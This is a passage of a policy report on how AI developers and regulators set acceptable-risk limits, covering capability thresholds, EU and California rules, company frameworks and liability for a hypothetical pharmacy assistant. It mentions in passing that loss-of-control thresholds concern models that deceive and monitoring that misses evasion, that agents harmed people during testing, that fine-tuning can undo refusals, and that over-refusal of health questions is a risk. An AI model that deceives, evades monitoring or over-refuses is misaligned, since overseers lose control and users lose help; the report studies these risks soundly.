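| Increase allowed per attempt | 0.1 percentage points | Arithmetic |
| Groups that finish after the difficult step | 10% | Expert judgement |
| Increase allowed at the difficult step | 1 percentage point | Arithmetic |
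| Exam score that gives this much help | 60% | Expert judgement and small trials |

The limit of 60% depends heavily on the estimates behind it. If 30% of groups would finish after the difficult step, instead of 10%, the limit falls to 47%. If only one group in 30 would finish, the limit rises to 100%, which no model could exceed. A company that wanted to release a model with a score of 80% would only have to argue that 5% of groups would finish.

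Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest splitting the estimate among several assessors. For a biological attack, each assessor might estimate how much a model helps with one stage: coming up with the idea, acquiring the material, increasing its quantity, preparing it or releasing it. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it harder to steer the result towards a particular answer. Companies could also bring in outsiders, and regulators could check the estimates.

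The invented risk model also omits the possibility that a widely available AI model might lead more groups to try. Each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success even without help, so five more attempts a year would use up the whole allowance of 0.01, and the exam would not detect them.

Choosing the risk threshold is the largest judgement. If a successful attack would kill 1,000 people, one additional attack a century is a very lax limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. At one in a million a year, the model could raise each group's chance of success by only one in ten million. No exam or trial could detect such a small increase, so the developer would have to show that the model gave attackers practically no help, or that safeguards prevented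 them from getting that help.

### Tiers and safety margins in the European code

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Measure 4.1 asks each company that signs it to define tiers for every systemic risk it identifies. The tiers have three required features:

- The company defines them by what a model can do. It may also include the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, or estimates of risk.
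- They are measurable.
- At least one is a tier that the model has not reached.

The company needs a tier that its models have not yet reached so that it has a higher limit to compare its next result with. It also outlines the safeguards it would need for each tier and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

The code requires every company to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Companies must always set tiers for these four. For other systemic risks, they may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

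When the company compares a model with its tiers, it has to leave a safety margin for three sources of uncertainty. The last column shows how each one applies to the invented exam.

| Source of uncertainty | Example in the code | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| The risk itself | The model becomes more capable after the assessment | Better software around the model adds six points within a year |
| The assessment | Testers do not bring out everything the model can do | The measured score is four points too low |
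| The safeguards | People get around them or switch them off | Filters stop 50% of groups from getting help, instead of 70% |

The first two rows add up to ten points, so the developer should act when a model scores 50%, even though the calculated limit is 60%. The filters matter once a model is over the limit. A model with a perfect score would raise the share of groups that get past the difficult step by three percentage points, so the filters must keep its help from at least two thirds of the groups. If they stop 70%, the average increase is 0.9 points, just under the one-point limit, but if they stop only 50%, it is 1.5 points. The developer should therefore want filters that stop far more than 70% in tests.

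A ten-point margin would not cover the disagreement about how many groups finish the attack, which alone could lower the limit by 13 points, from 60% to 47%. A margin for the test score does not make up for a bad risk model. Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that companies often left out safety margins altogether.

Under Measure 4.2, a company may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it has to add safeguards and assess the risks again. Where necessary, it must also restrict the model, keep it off the market or recall it.

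In the code, the European Commission leaves each company to set its own acceptable level of risk. It asks companies to estimate probability and severity, but accepts a description such as "moderate" as an estimate. Each company writes its own tiers, chooses its own margin and explains to the EU's AI Office why the result is acceptable. Two companies could therefore follow the code and tolerate very different amounts of risk.

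### What Anthropic and OpenAI count as too capable

Anthropic and OpenAI have published thresholds for weapons and for loss of human control. The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. Most subjects in OpenAI's framework have three tiers.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training | The model meaningfully helps novices (tier 2) |
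| New chemical or biological weapons | A well-funded team no longer needs one of a few hundred leading specialists | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can carry out the whole process without people (tier 3) |
| Loss of control | People rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and some ability to deceive | The model outperforms top experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect evasion (tier 3) |
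| Automated AI research | Models can replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Included under loss of control |

The two companies' descriptions for known weapons are similar, but they use the adverbs "significantly" and "meaningfully" where the invented example used one percentage point. Neither company attaches an acceptable probability of harm to its adverb, and Google DeepMind and Meta did not state one in their 2025 frameworks either. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI describes its decision as a holistic judgement based on all the evidence.

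Companies often describe likelihood in words instead of probabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes that severe misalignment that is both pervasive in a model and unknown to the company is "very unlikely". It calls some of the supporting conclusions "unlikely" and others "somewhat unlikely". Using such words is more honest than giving a precise figure without evidence, but nobody can add them up or compare them with a limit.

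OpenAI has applied a safety margin by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also treats a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may find ways to get more out of it. However, its public framework describes no capability levels for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may be more useful than testing beforehand.

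Companies also differ in what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues describe Meta's thresholds as tripwires, which lead to decisions such as not releasing a model or stopping its development. Anthropic and OpenAI instead require stronger safeguards at each higher level of capability. Google DeepMind, which calls its thresholds critical capability levels, also uses safety cases for some risks.

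Since February 2026, Anthropic has listed beside each threshold the measures it plans to take itself and those it recommends for the whole industry. For known weapons, it plans to keep filters that block dangerous requests and controls against theft of the model. For the industry, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

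### What California requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

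The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only a few kinds of cause, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. The law does not set a maximum acceptable probability, so a company could comply whether it accepted a chance of one in 100 or one in a million.

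OpenAI uses almost the same minimum size in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Its separate *Preparedness Framework* concerns much larger harms, on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal compliance documents, and reserves "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence. Anyone comparing two companies' thresholds therefore has to check which document each comes from.

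### Two thresholds reached in 2026

The *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

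OpenAI then required that work on Astra use its strictest security and that the model be monitored whenever it used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports that the company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored activity.

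OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the August announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold because, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company had strengthened its protections against harmful use. Even the framework's highest threshold therefore worked as a demand for more safeguards, not as a ban on release.

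The case also shows why the EU's code calls for a tier that has not yet been reached. OpenAI's description of Astra closely matches tier 3 for cyberattacks in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the May version has no tier 4. If Astra belongs in tier 3, OpenAI has to write a new tier to comply with the code. Otherwise it would have no threshold for deciding when an even more capable model needed stronger protection.

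*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a financial filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment concluding, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

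Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because Anthropic's threshold covers expected as well as observed progress. The test is whether AI capabilities are improving at twice the rate they would have reached without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate observed before such help. In Anthropic's illustration, if a normal year's improvement matches the gain from a ninefold increase in scale, a doubled rate would fit two years' progress into one, matching the gain from an 81-fold increase. The doubling must also plausibly be due to automation and not, for example, to a larger staff.

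Acting on expected progress is a sensible safety margin because it gives a company time to prepare. But outsiders can't test an expectation as they can test a released model, and they can't observe how quickly AI would have improved without AI's help. Anthropic's August report also listed revised thresholds for both automated research and new weapons, so readers judging whether the risk has grown have to separate changes in the models from changes in the wording.

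### Adding the risks together

A model can be within the limit for every separate risk and still be too dangerous overall. Suppose it poses ten independent risks of catastrophe, each with a probability of 1% a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%.

If ten independent risks each have a 1% chance of occurring in a given year, the chance that at least one occurs within ten years is 63%. To keep the total at 1% a year, the developer would have to hold each risk to about 0.1%.

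The risks may not be independent. If all ten could happen only after someone stole the model's weights, they might tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one could be as low as 1%. As with the layers of protection around an agent, the sum of their probabilities, here 10%, is a cautious estimate however the risks are related.

The way a company divides up its risks also affects how much total risk it allows. If it has a 1% limit for biological weapons and then splits the subject into viruses, bacteria and toxins with a 1% limit for each, it has nearly tripled what it allows. Koessler and colleagues describe how American space regulators avoided this. The regulators used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same as the old total of 90.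 A launch company could then accept more risk from debris if it reduced the risk from toxic gas.

Adding probabilities ignores severity. A 1% annual chance of an incident that kills 50 people contributes half an expected death a year, while a 1% annual chance of one that kills a million contributes 10,000. A company could add up expected deaths instead, but that total has no obvious way to include a manipulated election or a loss of privacy. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that methods from other industries will transfer easily to such a mixture of harms. They ask whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

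The EU's code requires companies to find each systemic risk acceptable as well as the overall risk. This is a sound rule because a limit on the total prevents many small risks from building up, and a limit on each risk prevents a company from excusing a serious danger by pointing to improvements elsewhere.

But a company cannot add up capability tiers, such as tier 2 for weapons and tier 3 for cyberattacks, to get a total. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies tend to judge risks one at a time in their frameworks and often leave out the overall judgement or do not explain it. A company that wants to make that judgement properly has to return to probabilities, however rough.

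### Capability without risk, and harm without capability

The most common objection to capability thresholds is that a capability is not a risk. In the invented example, suppose suppliers of biological materials begin checking their customers more carefully, and the share of groups that finish the attack after the difficult step drops from 10% to 5%. The exam limit should then rise from 60% to 80%. If the number of attempts doubles instead, the limit should fall to 50%. If a company keeps its threshold fixed while such conditions change, the risk it tolerates therefore changes.

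Testing a model is much more reliable than estimating how often terrorists will attack, which is why Koessler and colleagues want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. But companies still need to estimate the risk, because otherwise they can't know when their thresholds need to change.

Some thresholds also depend on how people use the model. Anthropic's threshold for loss of control applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Testing the model cannot establish either condition. Anthropic expects this risk to arise first inside AI companies, where a developer can observe its own use. The developer would know much less about how a government department used the model in its own systems, so for this risk it again needs some description of the setting.

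The tiers don't cover everyday harms. In the earlier example with 100 million users, a model whose medication answers caused about 50 separate deaths a year could remain in the lowest tier for weapons and cyberattacks.

Koessler and colleagues partly defend this omission by arguing that limits on developers are especially justified where one event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held accountable. A pharmacy chain can test its own assistant and answer for its mistakes, so the developer's framework need not include a limit on wrong doses. The defence is weaker when people ask the developer's own chatbot about doses, because no pharmacy chain is there to test the answers or take responsibility for them.

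Violations of rights fit capability thresholds even less well. A model used to sort job applications might rank older applicants slightly lower than equally qualified younger ones. This harm requires no advanced ability, and a more capable model might even discriminate less. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that capability-based criteria are poorly suited to such risks because performance tests alone do not reveal them. Some researchers have proposed thresholds for discrimination and deception, but others see serious difficulties in expressing a violation of rights as a probability and a severity.

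A company can respond that its framework was never meant to cover these harms. Anthropic, for instance, deals with them through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. This separation is reasonable as long as nobody treats a result below every threshold as evidence that a model is safe in general.

### Who chooses the limit

The Federal Aviation Administration limits how often catastrophic accidents may happen, and aircraft manufacturers have to meet that limit. AI companies mostly set their own limits. A company under pressure could set a tier so high that its next model won't reach it, or revise a tier that the model is about to reach. SB 53 penalises companies that ignore their own frameworks, and the EU's code makes them justify their tiers, but neither sets a common limit for all companies.

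Regulators have a practical reason to leave much of the work to companies, because detailed capability tests written into law might be obsolete within a year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators set the risk threshold and let companies derive capability thresholds from it. A limit stated as harm would stay valid as models changed, and companies would have a reason to find cheaper or better safeguards. The regulator would need enough expertise to check the companies' risk estimates, and might have to make its own.

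In the invented example, the regulator would choose the limit of 0.01 additional attacks a year. It could also supply the estimate of ten attempts, because a government knows more about attackers than an AI company does. The developer would derive the score of 60% and show the regulator each step. If the two disagreed, they could argue about whether 10% of groups would finish the attack, which would be much more useful than arguing about what "significantly" means.

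## Dividing risk acceptance between developers and deployers

Even when a regulator sets a limit on harm, several companies may share responsibility for meeting it. In the running example, these are the model's developer, the integrator that builds the medication assistant and the pharmacy chain that deploys it, each of which controls only part of the risk.

In industries that sell parts, the supplier states what its part can do and under which conditions, and the buyer checks those conditions before deciding whether the finished product is safe enough. A model developer could copy much of this method, but the method leaves out the total harm from all of a model's deployments. No buyer can see that total, so buyers alone can't decide how much risk to accept.

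### Parts for unknown products

A chip maker may design a microcontroller for car brakes before any carmaker has ordered one. ISO 26262 calls a safety-related part like this, developed without a particular vehicle in mind, a safety element out of context. Since there is no vehicle to analyse, the supplier assumes which functions the chip will perform, how dependable they must be and what other protection the car will have. It designs the chip to match and gives the carmaker a list of these assumptions of use. The carmaker must then confirm that each one is true of its own car.

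Suppose the chip sometimes freezes, and its supplier assumes that a separate timer will restart it within 10 milliseconds. A carmaker wants the chip for brakes that must recover within 5 milliseconds. The carmaker can't rely on the supplier's safety claim as it stands, because one of the claim's conditions is false. It can fit a faster timer, ask for a different chip, or show that a longer delay would be harmless in its car.

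Under IEC 61508, the supplier puts similar information in a safety manual. For hardware, the manual lists how the part can fail, the expected failure rates and the limits on its use. For software, it identifies the exact version and configuration that the supplier assessed. An engineer can use the failure rates directly in the calculation for a plant if the plant follows the manual.

In both standards, a supplier vouches only for its own part. A company that makes a chip for a car's brakes does not decide whether the brakes are safe enough, because it does not know how heavy the car is or how fast it goes.

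### A safety manual for a model

Developers already publish model cards and system cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limitations. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers have adopted these documents unevenly and that most organisations do not systematically list possible misuses. A safety manual would need more detail, because each claim must come with conditions an integrator can check. The entries below are for the invented model.

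| What the developer states | Assumption of use | Integrator's check |
|---|---|---|
| At most one dangerous answer per 1,000 questions about common medicines | Adults ask in English about their own medicines | Compare the test questions with real ones |
| The result applies to one dated version | The product uses only that version | Record the version with every answer |
| The developer tested the model as supplied | Nobody has fine-tuned it | Repeat the tests after any further training |
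| The developer's filters were on | They stay on | Check the settings before each release |
| Conversations had up to ten questions | The product ends longer ones | Try to continue past the limit |

A developer can honestly make all five statements. The condition on the version is the hardest to maintain. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out that developers change a model's weights, safety layers and system prompts after release, while deployers change their own prompts and the documents the model uses. The system a regulator inspects may therefore differ from the one running a week later.

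Such changes can be large. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy on the same questions about whether a number was prime fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version. A company that had tested the March version and then received the June one without noticing would have been relying on a result that no longer held.

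Many developers let customers choose a dated version of a model, but they eventually retire it. The integrator then needs enough notice to test the replacement. Judging 30,000 answers takes about 1,000 hours, so ten experts working 35 hours a week would need almost three weeks. With only two weeks' notice, the integrator would have to either switch to a model it had not finished testing or shut the assistant down.

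Once someone fine-tunes a model, the developer's claim about its risk no longer applies unless the developer tests the new version. The developer may never see the new training data, and if it has published the weights, it may not know that anyone has changed the model.

Developers' standard contracts generally promise much less than this manual would. They tend to offer the model "as is", with no warranty that its answers will be correct or suitable for any purpose. An integrator can still test the model, but has no agreed figure to start from and no remedy if a figure turns out to be wrong.

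### Splitting the pharmacy's limit

Suppose the integrator has no questions from real customers yet and must rely on the developer's manual. The developer has tested 3,000 questions in its assumed domain without finding a dangerous answer. By the 3/p rule, this supports a claim that at most one in 1,000 answers is dangerous. The true rate may be much lower, as it was when the chain tested the model on its own questions, but the developer has not shown that.

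The limit with a pharmacist is 1e-4. The integrator must therefore add a filter that reduces the rate by a factor of

1e-3 / 1e-4 = 10.

The filter reads each answer and withholds any that looks dangerous. If it misses one dangerous answer in ten, the numbers for a million questions a year are as follows.

| Stage | Who answers for it | Dangerous answers left |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | 1,000 |
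| Filter, misses 10% | Integrator | 100 |
| Pharmacist, misses 10% | Pharmacy chain | 10 |

One of the last ten causes serious harm, which is the maximum accepted for the chain. Each company now has a number it can test. If the developer's next version supports only 2e-3, the integrator knows at once that its filter must achieve a factor of 20.

Dividing the limit this way does not reduce the amount of testing much. To show at 95% confidence that the filter misses no more than 10%, the integrator has to give it 29 dangerous answers and see it catch them all. A model that gives one dangerous answer in 1,000 would need about 29,000 questions to produce that many. The integrator could instead test the complete assistant against the limit of 1e-4 with 30,000 questions.

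An integrator testing whether a model's dangerous answers get caught in a pharmacy could save time by writing such answers by hand, but these may be easier to spot than the model's own mistakes. The developer would be a better source, because it could collect real dangerous answers from all its testing and share them with every integrator. The integrator would still have to check that they resembled the mistakes the model makes in a pharmacy.

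### When the filter shares the model's mistakes

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the filter misses 10% of the particular mistakes this model makes. If the integrator builds the filter from the same language model, both may have learned the same false information about medicines. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 dangerous answers are slips, such as a misplaced decimal point, and the other 200 come from false information that both learned.

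| Source of the dangerous answer | Answers a year | Filter misses | Answers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 800 | 5% | 40 |
| Shared false belief | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

The filter misses 20% overall, so the assistant gives twice as many dangerous answers as the limit allows. An integrator that tested the filter only on slips would have measured a miss rate of 5% and expected 50 dangerous answers instead of 200.

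Engineers call this a common cause failure. The guidance in IEC 61508 allows for it with a beta factor, the share of a part's failures that would also disable its backup. With a beta factor of 10%, two relays that each fail on one demand in 100 would both fail on about one in 1,000, instead of the one in 10,000 expected if their failures were independent.

Models from different developers also share mistakes. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. An integrator therefore can't assume that a second supplier's filter will make errors independently of the model it checks. A program that looks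 up drug interactions in a database is more promising, because it doesn't depend on what a language model has learned.

The pharmacist isn't fully independent of the filter either. Only answers that the filter passes reach the pharmacist, so the dangerous ones may be unusually convincing. If the pharmacist misses 30% of the 100 dangerous answers that pass a good filter, instead of 10%, those answers lead to three serious harms a year. Only a test of the complete assistant would reveal this, and neither the developer nor the filter's supplier can run that test without the pharmacist.

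### A thousand acceptable decisions

Suppose 1,000 pharmacy chains each use the same model for a million questions a year. Each chain accepts one serious harm a year and stays within that limit. Together they have accepted 1,000 serious harms a year from one model, although nobody decided that 1,000 was acceptable.

No chain can see this total in its own records. A chain that averages one harm a year has a 37% chance of seeing none in a given year. Suppose one false belief about a pair of medicines causes 5% of the harms. That belief would injure 50 people a year across all the chains, but each chain would encounter it only once in 20 years on average. A chain that investigated its single case would probably conclude that it had been unlucky.

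If a faulty update makes dangerous answers ten times as common for one week, serious harms that week rise from about 19 to 192, but more than four in five chains would still see none. The developer could detect the change quickly if every chain reported its cases, but a chain that treats each case as a private matter with its customer has no reason to tell the developer.

One response is to divide a total among the deployers. If society will accept 100 serious harms a year from the model, each of the 1,000 chains may cause 0.1. With a pharmacist, the tolerable dangerous-answer rate falls from 1e-4 to 1e-5, and each chain needs 300,000 answers with no dangerous ones instead of 30,000. If another 1,000 chains start using the model, every allowance halves, and a chain that has done nothing new would fail its criterion.

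That would be hard to run, and it might be the wrong limit. If the chains' telephone advice used to cause 2,000 serious harms a year, replacing it with an assistant that causes 1,000 is an improvement. But each chain has only a thousandth of the evidence for that comparison. Medicines regulators solved a similar problem by collecting reports of side effects from doctors, pharmacists and patients everywhere, because a side effect that one doctor sees once in a career may be injuring hundreds of people. A model's developer or a regulator could collect reports of dangerous answers in the same way.

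### What EU law requires of each company

The EU's AI Act divides duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. In the pharmacy example, the integrator would normally be the assistant's provider, and the developer is the provider of the general-purpose model inside it. A chain that sells the assistant under its own brand may also become its provider.

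| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9(5) | Provider of a high-risk system | Reduce the remaining risk until it is acceptable | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 25 | Companies that supply or change high-risk systems | Share information; some become providers | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and report serious incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |
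| 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model for regulators and integrators | August 2025 |
| 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Test it, reduce systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents | August 2025 |

The dates in the first three rows are new. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, and Chaturvedi and colleagues describe them as in force, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Stand-alone systems, such as a program that sorts job applications, now have until 2 December 2027, as the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) shows. AI inside products that already need safety approval has until 2 August 2028. The amending law left the dates for general-purpose models' duties unchanged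 but widened the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

Article 9(5) is the closest the Act comes to a risk acceptance criterion. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires that the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". It doesn't set an acceptable level or specify who decides, so the provider has to make the first judgement. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the approach in the Commission's original draft unworkable. It recommended adding reasonableness and cost-benefit considerations, guidance from regulators and a bigger role for the people affected. The final text requires providers to reduce risks only as far as is technically feasible, but a technically feasible measure can still be disproportionately expensive. *Risk, Reasonableness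 and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes using ALARP to interpret acceptable risk, which would at least give providers a way to argue about cost.

The model's developer doesn't make this judgement unless it also provides a high-risk system. Article 55 requires the developer to deal with systemic risks, and the code of practice uses tiers of capability for these. Article 53 requires it to give integrators enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. That documentation covers the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses and how to connect it to other software. It doesn't have to include how often the model gives dangerous answers to medication questions, or in any other use.

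Article 25 partly fills this gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. The medication assistant might depend on a model, a hosting company, a filter and a database from four suppliers, any of which could change something at any time. Feakins and colleagues ask whether companies in high-risk fields will have to meet legal duties without access to the model's internal characteristics. They often will if the model is available only through the developer's servers.

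Incident reports may not reach the model's developer. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a pharmacy chain that uses a high-risk AI assistant would have to tell the assistant's provider and the authorities about a serious incident. The Act has no general rule that the provider must then tell the model's developer, so the provider's contract with the developer should require it.

### When a company that changes a model becomes responsible for it

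Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, treats companies that fine-tune models as a separate group from integrators and deployers. The Act has no such category, so a company that modifies someone else's AI has to check two rules.

The European Commission's *Article 25* makes a company the provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that used an ordinary office chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first would probably become a provider. The original provider must normally cooperate with the new one and give it information, unless it has clearly specified, for example in a usage policy, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

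The other rule concerns models. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold would be 10^25. A pharmacy chain that fine-tuned the model on its own conversations might use 10^20, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

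Under the compute rule, small companies that slightly adjust a model don't have to document the whole model. But the rule is a poor guide to safety, because a little training can undo a model's refusals or teach it a wrong dose. The developer's safety manual no longer applies to the altered model, and the company that altered it has no duty under Article 53 to write a new one.

### Liability for defective products

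EU member states must put the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products marketed after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use as well as its intended use.

A customer injured by the medication assistant could claim against the integrator as the assistant's maker, and against the developer if the model was a defective component. The chain may also count as a maker if the assistant carries its brand. Where several companies are liable, the customer can recover the full amount from any of them, and the companies have to settle the shares among themselves. They can't exclude their liability to the customer by contract.

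The directive fits the engineering method quite well. A developer can defend itself by showing that the fault lay in the assistant's design, for example because the integrator switched off the model's filters. But it stays responsible for defects that arise while the product is under its control, including those caused by updates. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes a maker itself. If the defect is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, a court can presume it once the injured person's claim looks likely.

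The directive is less clear about wrong answers. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive counts AI software as a product but still excludes information. Courts will therefore have to decide whether to treat a wrong dose from a chatbot as information or as a defect in the software that generated it.

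Liability also arises after the injury, so it doesn't set in advance how many injuries a company may accept. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed a member of the European Parliament about the gaps this left and the case for a new proposal. In some recent incidents, AI agents caused harm during testing, before they were commercially deployed, so there was no deployer to share responsibility with the developer.

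The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Its sponsors put more emphasis on civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The liability clause suits an agent that breaks into another company's computers. It suits the pharmacy less well, because the customer who receives a wrong dose is a user of the assistant rather than a third party, and the model has only answered a question. The EU directive is broader in this respect because it protects both users and bystanders.

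### The medical case

People use general-purpose models for medicine even when the developer says that the model has no medical purpose. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored medical advice without the involvement of a licensed professional. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it reported that more than 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. It described the new product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

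Models have become less likely to repeat such warnings in their answers. Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou put medical questions to several generations of models in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025). About 26% of the answers from 2022 models contained a medical disclaimer, compared with less than 1% from 2025 models. The absence of disclaimers weakens the claim that the developer discourages medical use.

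The answers can also resemble those of an approved medical device. Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested GPT-4 and Llama 3 in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025). They instructed the models to stay within the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) criteria for decision-support software that does not count as a device. Both models often gave device-like advice anyway when the question described an emergency.

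Regulators mostly look at what the manufacturer intends. EU law defines a medical device's intended purpose by the manufacturer's labels, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, wrote in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but likely to be one if someone develops, adapts or directs it towards medical purposes. US law also depends on intended use. It exempts some software that helps doctors make decisions, if they can check its reasoning, but has no matching exemption for software that advises patients.

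The pharmacy's assistant would probably count as a medical device in the EU. In a 2017 case about prescribing software, the Court of Justice ruled that a function is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect harmful drug interactions or excessive doses. The assistant would therefore probably need outside certification and count as high-risk under the AI Act, so its provider would eventually have to judge its remaining risk under Article 9(5).

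Suppose a customer closes the assistant and asks the developer's own chatbot the same question. The same model may give the same wrong answer, with no pharmacist to catch it. But if the developer has made no medical claim, the chatbot is probably not a medical device, so medical law does not require anyone to decide whether its risk is acceptable, even though it has fewer safeguards than the assistant.

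ISO/IEC Guide 51 would treat this differently, because it requires suppliers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Asking chatbots health questions is clearly foreseeable, since 230 million people already do it every week. There is still a good reason not to treat every chatbot as a medical device. If developers had to certify each health question in advance, many would make their models refuse, and some people would lose advice that would have sent them to a doctor in time. A developer that deploys its own chatbot could instead test it against a published provisional limit that assumes no pharmacist checks the answers.

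### Who may accept a risk for other people

A pharmacy customer who knows the risks can accept some of them for themselves, but other people who could be harmed can't give that consent. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that a sedative won't affect driving, the customer may hit a cyclist who has never heard of the pharmacy. The more people a decision puts at risk, the less sense it makes for one manager to make it alone.

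MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, specifies who may accept each level of risk. Engineers classify each risk as high, serious, medium or low, based on its severity and probability. A programme manager may accept medium and low risks. Serious risks need acceptance from the programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, and high risks from the service's senior acquisition executive. For serious and high risks, a representative of the system's future users must also formally agree. All of these approvals must be in place before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

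AI companies could copy the ranking, for example by letting a product manager accept the risk of rude answers while the board decides on risks of death. Anthropic already requires its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve some decisions. Including the user representative would also help, because someone who speaks for patients has less reason than a product manager to underestimate the harm.

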